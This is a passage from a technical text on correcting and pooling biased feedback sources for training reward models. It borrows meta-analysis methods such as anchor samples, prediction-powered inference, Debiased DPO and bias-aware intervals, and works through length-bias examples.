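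Fixing $a_0$ in advance takes the least computation because it requires no normalizing constant. If the assessors can give a standard deviation for the bias, the formula from the random-effects model converts it into a discount. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues list several rules that choose $a_0$ from the data instead. One of them, from Gravestock and Held, picks the value of $a_0$ under which the observed data are most probable. In the length example, this gives a discount of 0.06 and a pooled estimate of 0.22. With 100 times as many comparisons, the discount falls to 0.0006 and the estimate stays at 0.22. The rule avoids the drift back to the prior, but it leaves out uncertainty about the discount and attributes the whole disagreement to the comparisons.

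A team can also train the reward model once with each of several discounts, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and keep the discount that best predicts held-out labels. Chen and colleagues choose among priors in a similar way, by how well each one predicts outcomes for held-out patients in the current trial. They treat the result as exploratory because they use the same data to choose the prior and estimate the effect. For feedback, the held-out labels must come from the trusted source, because testing on the workers' own comparisons would favor discounts that reproduce the workers' bias.

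The held-out set also has to be fairly large. In the example with 100 careful comparisons by users, the estimated share for long answers was 45 per cent with a discount of zero, which ignores the workers' comparisons, and 60 per cent with those comparisons at full weight. If the true share is 45 per cent, ignoring the workers gives better predictions, but the expected advantage is only about 1.5 standard errors on another 100 careful comparisons, compared with nearly five on 1,000.

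## Correcting cheap feedback with a small trusted sample

A team that has careful judgements from its intended users can use them to correct the cheap labels, as well as to choose a discount. It measures how far the cheap labels differ from the careful ones and subtracts the difference. The careful judgements then serve as an anchor sample, a small set of trusted labels used to correct a larger, cheaper source. The amount to subtract comes from data, rather than from assessors' opinions as it did in bias adjustment. Medical statisticians use randomized trials in this way to correct observational studies.

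### The case against simple pooling

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve pooling of randomized and non-randomized evidence in network meta-analyses*, define naïve pooling as combining trials and non-randomized studies in a model that ignores study design. This definition includes an ordinary random-effects model, even in a review that discusses confounding in the text but does not adjust the calculation for it. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found naïve pooling in 74 per cent of network meta-analyses (which compare several treatments at once) containing both designs, though its sample was small and old.

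Adding observational studies to trials can change a review's conclusion. *An empirical evaluation of the impact scenario of pooling bodies of evidence* examined 118 medical questions with evidence from both trials and cohort studies. The trials alone ruled out "no effect" for about a third of the questions, and the pooled studies for about half. Pooling changed the trials' conclusion in nearly 30 per cent of cases, mostly without reversing the direction of the effect. The trials' median weight in the pooled results was only 40 per cent. The extra precision is an improvement only if the cohort studies are right, and pooling is not a test of that.

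Some evidence is more favourable to pooling. *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials* examined 56 meta-analyses in kidney medicine and found no significant difference between the two designs' estimates in 48 of them. But the median meta-analysis had only three trials, so these comparisons would have missed many real differences.

Results from the two designs can also differ without either being wrong. Cameron and colleagues point out that a trial usually estimates the effect of starting a treatment, while an observational study may estimate the effect of actually taking it. Similarly, a hurried comparison may measure which answer looks better at a glance. If so, averaging it with a careful judgement gives a result that measures neither the rater's first impression nor their considered opinion.

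### Using a trial to correct an observational study

If a trial and an observational study each give one estimate of the same effect, the difference between the two estimates the observational study's bias. But subtracting that difference from the observational estimate gives the trial's estimate back, so the observational study adds nothing. The subtraction helps only if the bias follows a simpler pattern than the effect does.

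Lin and colleagues describe one such method, which Kallus and colleagues published in 2018. The analyst uses the observational data to estimate how the treatment effect varies with patients' characteristics, and compares these estimates with the trial's. She then fits a simple function, such as a straight line, to the differences and subtracts it from the observational estimates. The method assumes that the bias in the observational estimates has this form, and that patients with the same characteristics would respond alike in both studies.

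For example, suppose hurried comparisons estimate the reward for length on 20 topics with almost no noise, and a trusted sample estimates it with a standard error of 0.40 per topic. If the hurried workers' bias is the same on every topic, the average difference between the two sets of estimates measures it with a standard error of 0.40/√20, or 0.09. Subtracting that average from the hurried estimates gives each topic a corrected estimate with the same standard error of 0.09. If the bias can differ on every topic, each topic's own difference has to be subtracted, which returns the trusted estimate and its standard error of 0.40. Lin and colleagues report that a later generalization of the method also gains nothing when the bias can vary in all the ways the effect can.

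Cheng and Cai (2021), in *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects*, change the weight of the observational study instead of subtracting its bias. Their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_r + \eta\,(\hat\theta_o - \hat\theta_r)$$

where $\hat\theta_r$ comes from the trial, $\hat\theta_o$ from the observational study, and η is the observational study's weight. They choose η to keep the variance low, with a penalty that grows with the gap between the two estimates. For a single effect and two independent estimates with standard errors $s_r$ and $s_o$, their method simplifies to

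$$\eta = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,(\hat\theta_o - \hat\theta_r)^2}{s_r^2 + s_o^2}\right)$$

κ sets the strength of the penalty. When the estimates agree, η is the usual inverse-variance weight. As the estimates move apart, η falls, and beyond a certain gap it is exactly zero, so the analyst uses only the trial. In the example about the reward for 100 extra words, the comparisons gave 0.60 (standard error 0.10), and the demonstrations and corrections together gave 0.16 (0.16). With κ = 0.1, the comparisons get a weight of about 0.4 and the result is about 0.35. With κ = 0.3, they get no weight and the result is 0.16.

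Cheng and Cai tested the method on simulated data in which about 8 per cent of the people were in the trial. When the observational estimates were unbiased, the squared error was 83 to 88 per cent lower than with the trial alone. When the estimates were badly biased, the error was similar to the trial's. But Cheng and Cai chose the penalty κ with the help of a separate data set of 20,000 people, and a team with a few hundred trusted labels would have to choose it with far less data.

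Falling back on the trial also works best when the bias is large enough to notice. A moderate bias can make the estimate worse yet be too small for a small trial to distinguish from noise. Lin and colleagues cite a bound for a similar method, which picks the weight that minimizes the estimated error. In the worst case, its expected squared error is 2.25 times that of the trial alone.

### What could serve as the trial

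A team can easily copy a clinical trial's random assignment by choosing at random which answers to show and in what order. This evens out position effects, but it doesn't make the judgements valid, because a hurried worker may still prefer a padded answer.

If the team picks at random which cheaply labelled pairs also get a trusted label, the bias it measures on those pairs should match the bias on the rest, apart from noise. If it picks only the pairs that the workers found hard, it measures the bias on hard pairs, which may differ from the bias on the others.

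The trusted labels could come from expert deliberation, in which several experts read both answers in full and discuss them before they vote. This avoids hasty judgments and can catch errors that users would miss. However, the experts may want less explanation than users do, and discussion can lead everyone to vote according to one person's taste.

Tasks with a known reward, such as judging answers that contain planted errors, leave little doubt about which label is right. Like other calibration tasks, they measure only internal bias, and people may respond differently to planted errors than to real ones.

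Measured outcomes are the closest parallel to deaths in a medical trial. A team could give users long or short answers at random and count how many come back with the same question. This is a randomized trial, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. But a user who doesn't come back may be satisfied or may have given up. Detecting small differences in outcomes also takes large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 28 per cent in repeated questions, the team would need about 8,000 users in each group.

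Careful comparisons by the intended users seem the best main anchor for length, because they address the target question directly. Experts would be better for factual accuracy, which users often can't judge. An outcome trial could check whether the anchor is sound.

Every trusted sample has some bias, and the correction passes that bias on to the result. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use human choices to correct AI labels for image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. They note that people sometimes favour photorealism over following the prompt, so a generator corrected towards those choices may do the same. One of their two data sets came from self-selected users of a web application. The other has more curated prompts, which makes it cleaner but less representative of ordinary use.

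A small trusted sample may also leave out many of the cases it is meant to correct. Yu, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Two-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis Framework*, studied how not nursing an infant affects a mother's weight, using a trial of 18 monkeys and 591 observational records. The monkeys in the trial were 6 to 8 years old, while females in the colony breed from 3 to 18. However well the researchers ran the trial, it contains no direct evidence about most of those ages. Likewise, an anchor sample from one topic can't show how workers misjudge answers on another. To address the problem in their study, Yu and colleagues calculate intervals that remain valid under stated amounts of bias in both the trial and the observational data.

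### Correcting one number

Much cheap feedback now comes from language models that compare answers in place of people, and these AI judges have biases of their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that they favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Pham and colleagues found that the model Qwen2.5-VL, when judging images, favours a consistent style and gives too little weight to photorealism.

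Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs. The team draws another 500 pairs at random from the same pool and has both the judge and careful readers label them. On these anchor pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 68 per cent of the time and people prefer it 55 per cent of the time. The judge's bias is therefore about 13 points, and the corrected share is

$$70 - (68 - 55) = 57 \text{ per cent}$$

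If the team simply added the 500 human labels to the judge's 10,000, the share would be 69.3 per cent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023. Xia and colleagues trace its structure to estimators that survey statisticians developed decades earlier. The method has an advantage over the medical version, in which each patient is normally in only one study, because a judge and a person can label the same pair of answers. Whatever makes the longer answer in a pair an easy choice therefore affects both labels and partly cancels in the difference between them.

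The size of this advantage depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on a share *q* of the *n* anchor pairs, and *d* is the difference between their overall shares, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_J(1-p_J)}{N} + \frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

where $p_J$ is the judge's share on the *N* other pairs. With 25 per cent disagreement, the standard error is 2.2 points. The 500 human labels alone also have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 10,000 AI labels have added almost nothing. With 15 per cent disagreement, the standard error is 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 860 human labels.

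The team can do better by adjusting the size of the correction, as a later version called PPI++ does. It starts from the human share on the anchor pairs and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two shares:

$$55 + \lambda\,(70 - 68), \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{judge}, \text{human})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})}$$

The covariance and variance refer to the labels on individual pairs. Setting λ to 1 gives 57 per cent, as before, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

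| Judge and people disagree on | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of pairs | 1.7 points | 0.73 | 1.6 points |
| 25% of pairs | 2.2 points | 0.51 | 1.9 points |
| 37% of pairs | 2.7 points | 0.25 | 2.2 points |

With 37 per cent disagreement, the full correction is noisier than using the human labels alone. The best λ avoids the extra noise but improves very little on the human labels.

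Adding more AI labels doesn't help much. If the AI judge and the careful readers disagree on 25 per cent of pairs, an unlimited number of AI labels would reduce the standard error only from 2.21 to 2.16 points. Increasing the number of anchor pairs from 500 to 2,000 would reduce it to 1.2. The anchor labels also need to come from enough people. If ten readers label 50 pairs each and their disagreements with the judge have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 4.0 points. If the team's assessors also think the careful readers could be biased, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total uncertainty is 5.5 points even when the labels are independent.

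### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training of a language model. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write it than a fixed reference model, times a constant β. This β controls how far the model may move from the reference, and is not the rationality coefficient. For two answers *A* and *B*, the reward difference, or margin, is

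$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

where π is the probability under the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference. The loss is the negative log-likelihood from the Bradley–Terry model. With $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, it is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label *z* favours *A* (*z* = 1) and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it favours *B* (*z* = 0).

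Debiased DPO then has four steps:

1. The AI judge labels *N* pairs of answers, and the developer calculates the average loss on those labels.
2. The judge also labels the *n* pairs that people have labelled.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the developer takes the loss under the judge's label minus the loss under the human label, and averages these differences with weights $w_i$.
4. The developer subtracts this average from the loss in step 1 and trains the model to minimize the result.

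In symbols, with $\hat z$ for the judge's labels and *z* for the human ones,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(m_j, \hat z_j)\ -\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(m_i, \hat z_i) - \ell(m_i, z_i)\big]$$

The bracket simplifies to $(z_i - \hat z_i)\,m_i$. It is zero when the judge and the person agree, so only disagreements correct the model, and each one pulls the margin towards the human choice. If the model had only one margin to learn, that of a long answer over a short one, and all weights were 1, the minimum in the earlier example would be at exactly 57 per cent.

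The weights are needed because the human-labelled answers may come from a different place than the AI-labelled ones. In the experiments, the human set came from existing collections, while the model being trained wrote the answers for the AI set. Each pair gets the density ratio

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(A)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(B)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ are the chances that each set's process would produce the answer. If both answers in a pair are twice as likely in the AI set, the pair counts four times. Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that learns to distinguish the two sets. Uneven weights use up some of the human data. If half of 500 anchor pairs have a weight of 0.2 and the rest 1.8, they are worth about 305 equally weighted pairs.

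The method can handle a judge with any amount of bias, but the human and AI sets must have the same mix of prompts, and the human set must include every kind of answer found in the AI set. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the lost reward. The bound shrinks as the judge agrees more with people, which is consistent with the calculation for one number.

In the simplified formula, the correction for a pair where the judge and the person disagree is a straight line in *m*, with no minimum. A very flexible model could therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the margins of those few pairs further and further apart. The proofs by Xia and colleagues and by Pham and colleagues exclude this by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, a team would need to limit training or cap the margins.

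A yes-or-no label from the judge also adds noise. If people and the judge each choose the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time, they will disagree 48 per cent of the time by chance, even though the judge has no bias. If the judge reports "60 per cent" instead of making a choice, the difference between its label and the human one has half the variance (0.24 instead of 0.48). Xia and colleagues prove their strongest efficiency result for a version of a second method that uses such probabilities.

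### How well it worked with AI judges

In three experiments, Xia and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge. In the main comparisons, a fifth of the labels were trusted. The table shows how often, in percent, the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of alternatives.

| Task | Planted bias | Judge agrees with trusted labels | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for all pairs |
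|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer in close calls | 63% | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries | Favours longer summaries | 63% | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | Favours text the judge itself finds likely | 67% | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The correction therefore closed between 29 and 55 per cent of the gap between mixed labels and a full set of trusted ones. The intervals are about ±1 point for the first two tasks and ±1.9 for dialogue, and they don't include the variation between training runs. For summaries, the method also helped when only 5 per cent of the labels were trusted, raising the win rate from 67.1 to 69.5. The density-ratio weights made little difference on the summary task, where the win rate was 74.6 with them and 74.0 without.

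The experiments used no human labels. A sentiment classifier provided the trusted labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 provided them for the other two tasks and also judged the results. When a GPT model that wasn't used in training judged instead, the gains were smaller, from 71.9 to 74.1 for summaries and from 53.8 to 55.4 for dialogue. The experiments show that the method can undo a planted bias relative to another model's preferences, but not how well it would work with human labels, which are noisier and may come from only a few annotators.

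The main comparisons also leave out a model trained on the trusted fifth alone, which is needed to tell whether the AI labels helped. This matters because the judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33 to 37 per cent of pairs, and in the one-number example, a full correction at that level was worse than ignoring the judge. That result may not carry over to training a model, because the AI-labelled pairs also give it a wider range of answers to learn from. *ABC-Align* (2026), a newer prediction-powered method, includes the trusted-only baseline and is tested on reward models as well as DPO.

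The second method from Xia and colleagues, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. At every step of training, it has the judge compare newly written answers with the reference model's, and it subtracts the bias measured on the human set. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6 to 69.8 when Haiku judged, but lowered it slightly, from 67.7 to 67.0, when GPT judged. A variant that gives the trusted labels an extra term reached 75.8 with Haiku and 72.2 with GPT. Some of that improvement may come from the extra term also halving the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model.

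### The version for image generators

Pham and colleagues applied the correction to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They took 5,000 pairs of images, kept the human labels for 1,250 and had Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. Unlike Xia and colleagues, they compared the method with training on the human labels alone. The scores below for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people choose.

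| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

For the smaller generator, mixing in the AI labels gave worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, using a quarter of the human labels worked about as well as using all of them. The standard deviation across random seeds was below 0.02, so the differences are not just noise from image generation.

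Pham and colleagues had also used PickScore to select the 5,000 clearest pairs, which could favour the method. With randomly chosen pairs, the gain for the smaller generator shrank from 0.20 to 0.06, but the debiased model still matched the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the debiased model to the one trained on mixed labels 57.3 per cent of the time for visual quality and 54.1 per cent for general preference. The difference in how well the images followed the prompt was not significant. For general preference, they chose the model trained on all 5,000 human labels over the debiased one 54.0 per cent of the time. These human comparisons are better evidence than the automatic scores, and they suggest that the correction recovers part of what the missing human labels would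 have added.

The benefit was smaller when the judge was better. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 83 per cent of pairs in this data set and 93 per cent in a second one, where the PickScore gains were only 0.02 and 0.03. Pham and colleagues don't guarantee that the correction never does harm, since estimating it adds noise. The debiased model did almost as well with a judge that agreed with people only half the time, which is no better than chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra weight that the correction gives to human labels.

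The correction also needs a judge that has not learned from the anchor labels. A judge that has already fitted those labels will agree with them, so its measured bias on the anchor pairs will be close to zero even if its bias is large elsewhere. When the generator labelled its own training pairs, which Pham and colleagues call double-dipping, the gain was only 0.05.

### What other kinds of feedback would need

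Both teams designed their methods for AI labels, which are unusually easy to correct because a developer can run the judge on any pair that people have labelled. To correct hurried human comparisons, the developer only needs to mix the anchor pairs into the workers' normal tasks and use the workers' labels in place of the judge's.

One proposal is to extend the method to corrections and demonstrations. On the cautious reading, a correction is a comparison between the original answer and the edited one, and the cheap label always favours the edit. Trusted readers could compare a random sample of these pairs without knowing which version is the original. If they prefer the edit in 80 of 100 pairs, the developer can apply Debiased DPO, using the 20 disagreements to correct for bias in the cheap labels. This would catch edits that made an answer worse, but not editors who stopped too early, because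 readers would still prefer a slightly improved answer to the original. To catch those, the developer would need a second editor with plenty of time to rework the same drafts.

For demonstrations, the team could ask trusted readers to compare each expert's answer with one from the assistant, though this has the same limitation. Subtracting the losses on two demonstrations for the same prompt would be very noisy, since two people rarely write the same text even when they want the same thing. Correcting one feature at a time would be more practical, by comparing what experts write with the finished drafts they choose, as in the earlier test of typing effort. Suppose 42.5 per cent of 200 expert answers are long, and that on a random 100 of the same prompts the experts wrote a long answer 42 times but chose one 50 times. The corrected share is 42.5 − (42 − 50), or 50.5 per cent, so most of the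 experts' apparent preference for short answers came from the effort of writing.

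## Testing for conflict between sources

Before a team pools its sources, it should check whether they disagree by more than noise would explain. It can compare the estimates in pairs, compute a single measure of disagreement across all the sources, refit the model leaving out one source at a time, and compare direct with indirect evidence. None of these checks can detect an error that every source shares.

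### Comparing the estimates

In the example about the reward for 100 extra words, the comparisons gave 0.60, the demonstrations 0.20 and the corrections 0.10, with standard errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$:

| Pair | Difference | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
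| Comparisons and corrections | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The comparisons reward length three times as strongly as the demonstrations do, but neither gap is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Cochran's *Q*, used earlier to estimate τ², also tests all the sources together. If they all measure the same quantity without bias, *Q* follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it is 5.70 on 2 degrees of freedom, just short of the 5.99 needed for significance (p = 0.058). The comparisons contribute only 1.63, less than the demonstrations (1.85) or the corrections (2.22), even though they are the source that disagrees with the other two. This is because they have 71 per cent of the weight and so pull the pooled estimate towards themselves. A team that assumes the source with the largest term in *Q* is the biased one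 may therefore pick the wrong source.

With three sources, the test has little power. If the biases were what the assessors expected (0.30 for the comparisons, 0 for the demonstrations and −0.05 for the corrections), *Q* would reach significance only 32 per cent of the time. If only the comparisons were biased, their bias would have to be 0.58, more than the pooled estimate of 0.47, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Unlimited comparisons would lower this detectable bias only to 0.48, while four times as many demonstrations and corrections would lower it to 0.39.

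The test still detects a large conflict, such as the one over whether a long or a short answer is better. The estimates there were +0.40, −0.30 and −0.20, and *Q* is about 18 (p = 0.0001). *Q* was 30 before the team allowed for repeated labels from the same workers, because standard errors that are too small exaggerate a conflict.

### Leaving each source out

Medical reviewers often repeat an analysis with one study missing each time, as *Comparative efficacy of non-pharmacological interventions for post-stroke cognitive impairment* does to test how robust its findings are. For the length example, the results are:

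| Source left out | Pooled estimate (standard error) | *Q* for the other two | Gap between the omitted source and the others | p for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 (0.08) | 5.70 | | |
| Comparisons | 0.16 (0.16) | 0.10 | +0.44 | 0.02 |
| Demonstrations | 0.53 (0.09) | 3.45 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Corrections | 0.52 (0.09) | 3.20 | −0.42 | 0.11 |

Only the comparisons change the conclusion. Without them, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.15 to 0.47 and includes zero.

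The gap of 0.44 is significant even though *Q* is not, because the test of the gap targets one specific suspicion. The team can use the p-value unadjusted if it planned the test in advance, which the published evidence on length would justify. If it picked the largest of three gaps after seeing them, it should multiply the p-value by three, which gives an inconclusive value of about 0.05. The result also doesn't show which side is wrong. Experts and editors may share a bias toward brevity, so the source that disagrees with them could be the accurate one.

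### Direct and indirect evidence

Network meta-analysis includes pairs of treatments that no trial has compared directly. If trials have compared *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, the analyst can add the two differences to estimate the difference between *A* and *C*, and the variances add as well. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, use the term incoherence for a disagreement between such sources of information. The usual test, called node-splitting, separates the direct from the indirect evidence on one pair and compares the two:

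$$z = \frac{\hat d_{\text{direct}} - \hat d_{\text{indirect}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{direct}} + v_{\text{indirect}}}}$$

A team can set up the same test with feedback. In an invented example, paid workers rate the assistant's drafts 0.50 above the experts' answers (standard error 0.10), and a group of editors rates edited drafts 0.30 above the originals (standard error 0.20). Together, these ratings imply that the edited drafts should beat the experts' answers by 0.80 (standard error 0.22). When users compare the edited drafts with the experts' answers directly, the difference is 0.10 (standard error 0.25). The direct and indirect estimates differ by 0.70, with a standard error of 0.34 and a p-value of 0.04. One explanation is that the workers overrated the drafts because they were longer than the experts' answers.

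The test would miss that bias if all three groups had it. A fixed bonus for every 100 words adds up to the same total along both routes, so the direct and indirect estimates would agree but be equally wrong. For the same reason, a loop of comparisons within one group of workers can't reveal how much that group favours length.

Node-splitting often has little power too. In *Optimal adjuvant chemotherapy for resected pancreatic adenocarcinoma*, the direct estimate for one pair of treatments was −0.48 and the indirect estimate was +0.47, but the p-value for the difference was 0.19. *Efficacy and safety of six immunoadsorption treatments for severe lupus nephritis* also reports no significant inconsistency, but warns that such tests may miss it in networks with sparse data.

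### How much bias the result can survive

Since a weak test can't rule out bias, a team can instead ask how much bias would overturn its conclusion. Zou and Ding do this with bias-aware meta-analysis. They treat each source's bias as a fixed unknown number and assume only that it is at most *B* in either direction. They express this bound in standardized units, but it is easier to follow in the units of the estimate.

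The method keeps the fixed-effect estimate $\hat\theta$ and its standard error *s*. The bias in $\hat\theta$ is a weighted average of the sources' biases, so it can't exceed *B* either. To allow for the worst case, the interval becomes

$$\hat\theta \pm s\,L, \qquad L = \text{95th percentile of } |Z + B/s|$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. This is a folded normal distribution. With *B* = 0, *L* is the usual 1.96. Once *B* is larger than *s*, the half-width is almost exactly *B* + 1.645*s*. The multiplier is 1.645 because a bias in one direction puts nearly all of the interval's misses on one side.

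| Largest bias allowed in any source | 95% interval for the reward per 100 words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 to 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 to 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.91 |

The maximum bias for significance is the bound at which the interval first touches zero. With $t = \hat\theta/s$, which is 5.61 here, it solves

$$\Phi\big(|t| - B/s\big) - \Phi\big(-|t| - B/s\big) = 0.95$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The solution is *B* = 0.33. The positive result therefore survives a bias of up to about 0.33 in every source, even if all the biases point the same way.

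The minimum bias for compatibility is the smallest bound that the disagreement between the sources does not rule out. If the sources are biased, *Q* tends to be larger and follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Its noncentrality, which measures how far the biases push *Q* up, is at most

$$\Lambda = \frac{B^2}{s^2}\left[1 - \min_{\pm}\Big(\sum_j \pm\lambda_j\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the fixed-effect weight of source *j* and the minimum is over all combinations of plus and minus signs. In the length example, the worst case makes the comparisons too high by *B* and the other two sources too low by *B*, which gives Λ = 116*B*². The analyst raises *B* until the p-value of the observed *Q* reaches 0.05. Here it is already 0.058 at *B* = 0, so the minimum is zero. That reflects the weakness of the test with three sources more than any real agreement between them.

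Zou and Ding also give simple approximations, which put the minimum at 0.24 and the maximum at 0.47 in this example. The exact values are 0 and 0.33. The approximations are far off because they assume many studies, and the one for the minimum also assumes that no single study dominates the weights.

Whether 0.33 is reassuring depends on how large the biases could be. The assessors expected the comparisons to be off by 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This implies a 43 per cent chance that the bias in the comparisons alone exceeds 0.33. If the other two sources are unbiased, the comparisons can be off by 0.47 before the result loses significance, and the chance of a larger bias is about one in five. The conclusion that users want longer answers is therefore fragile, though the fixed-effect interval makes it look secure.

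Zou and Ding suggest judging the plausible range from the distance between each source and the pooled estimate. The distances are 0.13 for the comparisons, 0.27 for the demonstrations and 0.37 for the corrections, and the last is already above the maximum. The figure for the comparisons is misleadingly low because they make up most of the pooled estimate. Their distance from the other two sources is 0.44.

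Sometimes no bound on the bias is both large enough to be compatible with the data and small enough for a significant result. For the choice between long and short answers, the sources conflict so much that at least one bias must be about 0.19 or more, but the pooled interval includes zero even when no bias is assumed. Zou and Ding call this a null result.

The method was applied to 15 trials of antidepressants and 8 of psychedelic-assisted therapy, which measured how far patients' scores fell on a depression scale. Converted into points on that scale, the results ranged from 2.1 to 12.8 for the antidepressants and from 0.5 to 10.2 for the psychedelics. Any recovery that would have happened without treatment would affect every trial, so it can't be detected from the distances between trials, and the results may be less robust than they look.

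A single bound on bias is also crude when a team trusts some sources more than others. Yu and colleagues allow a different amount of bias in each source. They show that combining a trial with an observational study makes the conclusion more robust than using either alone, though it doesn't remove the biases.

### Finding the feature behind a conflict

When sources conflict, the team needs to know what they disagree about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method that looks for such features automatically:

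1. A program converts both answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, learns the typical ways in which the two answers differ.
3. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

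A team investigating length would leave out the control in the last step.

Movva and colleagues compared seven data sets and found features that people liked in one but disliked in another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such data sets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting signals may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

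The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, while its other scores barely changed. The method located the conflict, but the researchers had to decide which side was right. Another limitation is that the features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them.

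If the labels alone aren't enough to make that decision, the team can collect an anchor sample that targets the feature, using pairs that differ a lot in it. For example, if the reward grows in proportion to length, estimating the reward per 100 words with a standard error of 0.10 would take about 400 careful comparisons between answers that differ by 100 words, but only about 100 between answers that differ by 200.

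### Keeping several candidate rewards

Until the anchor labels arrive, an average may be the worst summary of the conflict. Suppose two sources give estimates of +0.60 and −0.60, each with a standard error of 0.10. Multiplying their likelihoods gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.07. The learner becomes more confident, even though zero is six of the original standard errors away from both estimates.

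Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, recommend keeping a broad range of candidate rewards when sources conflict. In one example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheaper ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Her words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her past choices imply about 11 cents. Averaging the two reward functions makes an hour worth $1, so the assistant books the 5-hour flight, which neither source favours. If it keeps every value from 11 cents to $9, each of the four flights is best for some of them, and the assistant has a reason to ask her which she prefers.

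Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method takes two conflicting reward functions and simulates agents that follow each one. It mixes the agents' behaviour in random proportions and infers the reward function that best explains each mixture, which produces a collection of candidates. They prove that acting on any candidate earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two originals. This gives no protection if both originals are wrong in the same way. They tested the method only in a small simulated kitchen, with rewards that were weighted sums of features. When one function rewarded cake and the other toast, the best plan was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. The method balanced the two rewards better than simpler methods did, but the agent occasionally did nothing at all.

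Two candidate reward functions may be enough for the assistant, one that gives 0.60 per 100 words, based on the comparisons, and one that gives 0.16, based on the other two sources. The conflict matters only where they lead to different decisions. For example, if adding a 100-word caveat lowers the reward for clarity by 0.30, the total reward rises under the first function and falls under the second, so the team should ask people about cases like this one.

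### Disagreement that is not error

Sources can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. Suppose half of the users value a long answer at +1 relative to a short one, and the other half at −1. Together they choose the long answer 50 per cent of the time, so a single reward function fitted to their choices gives both answers the same reward, even though every user has a preference. An assistant trained on that reward will often give each group the answer it likes less.

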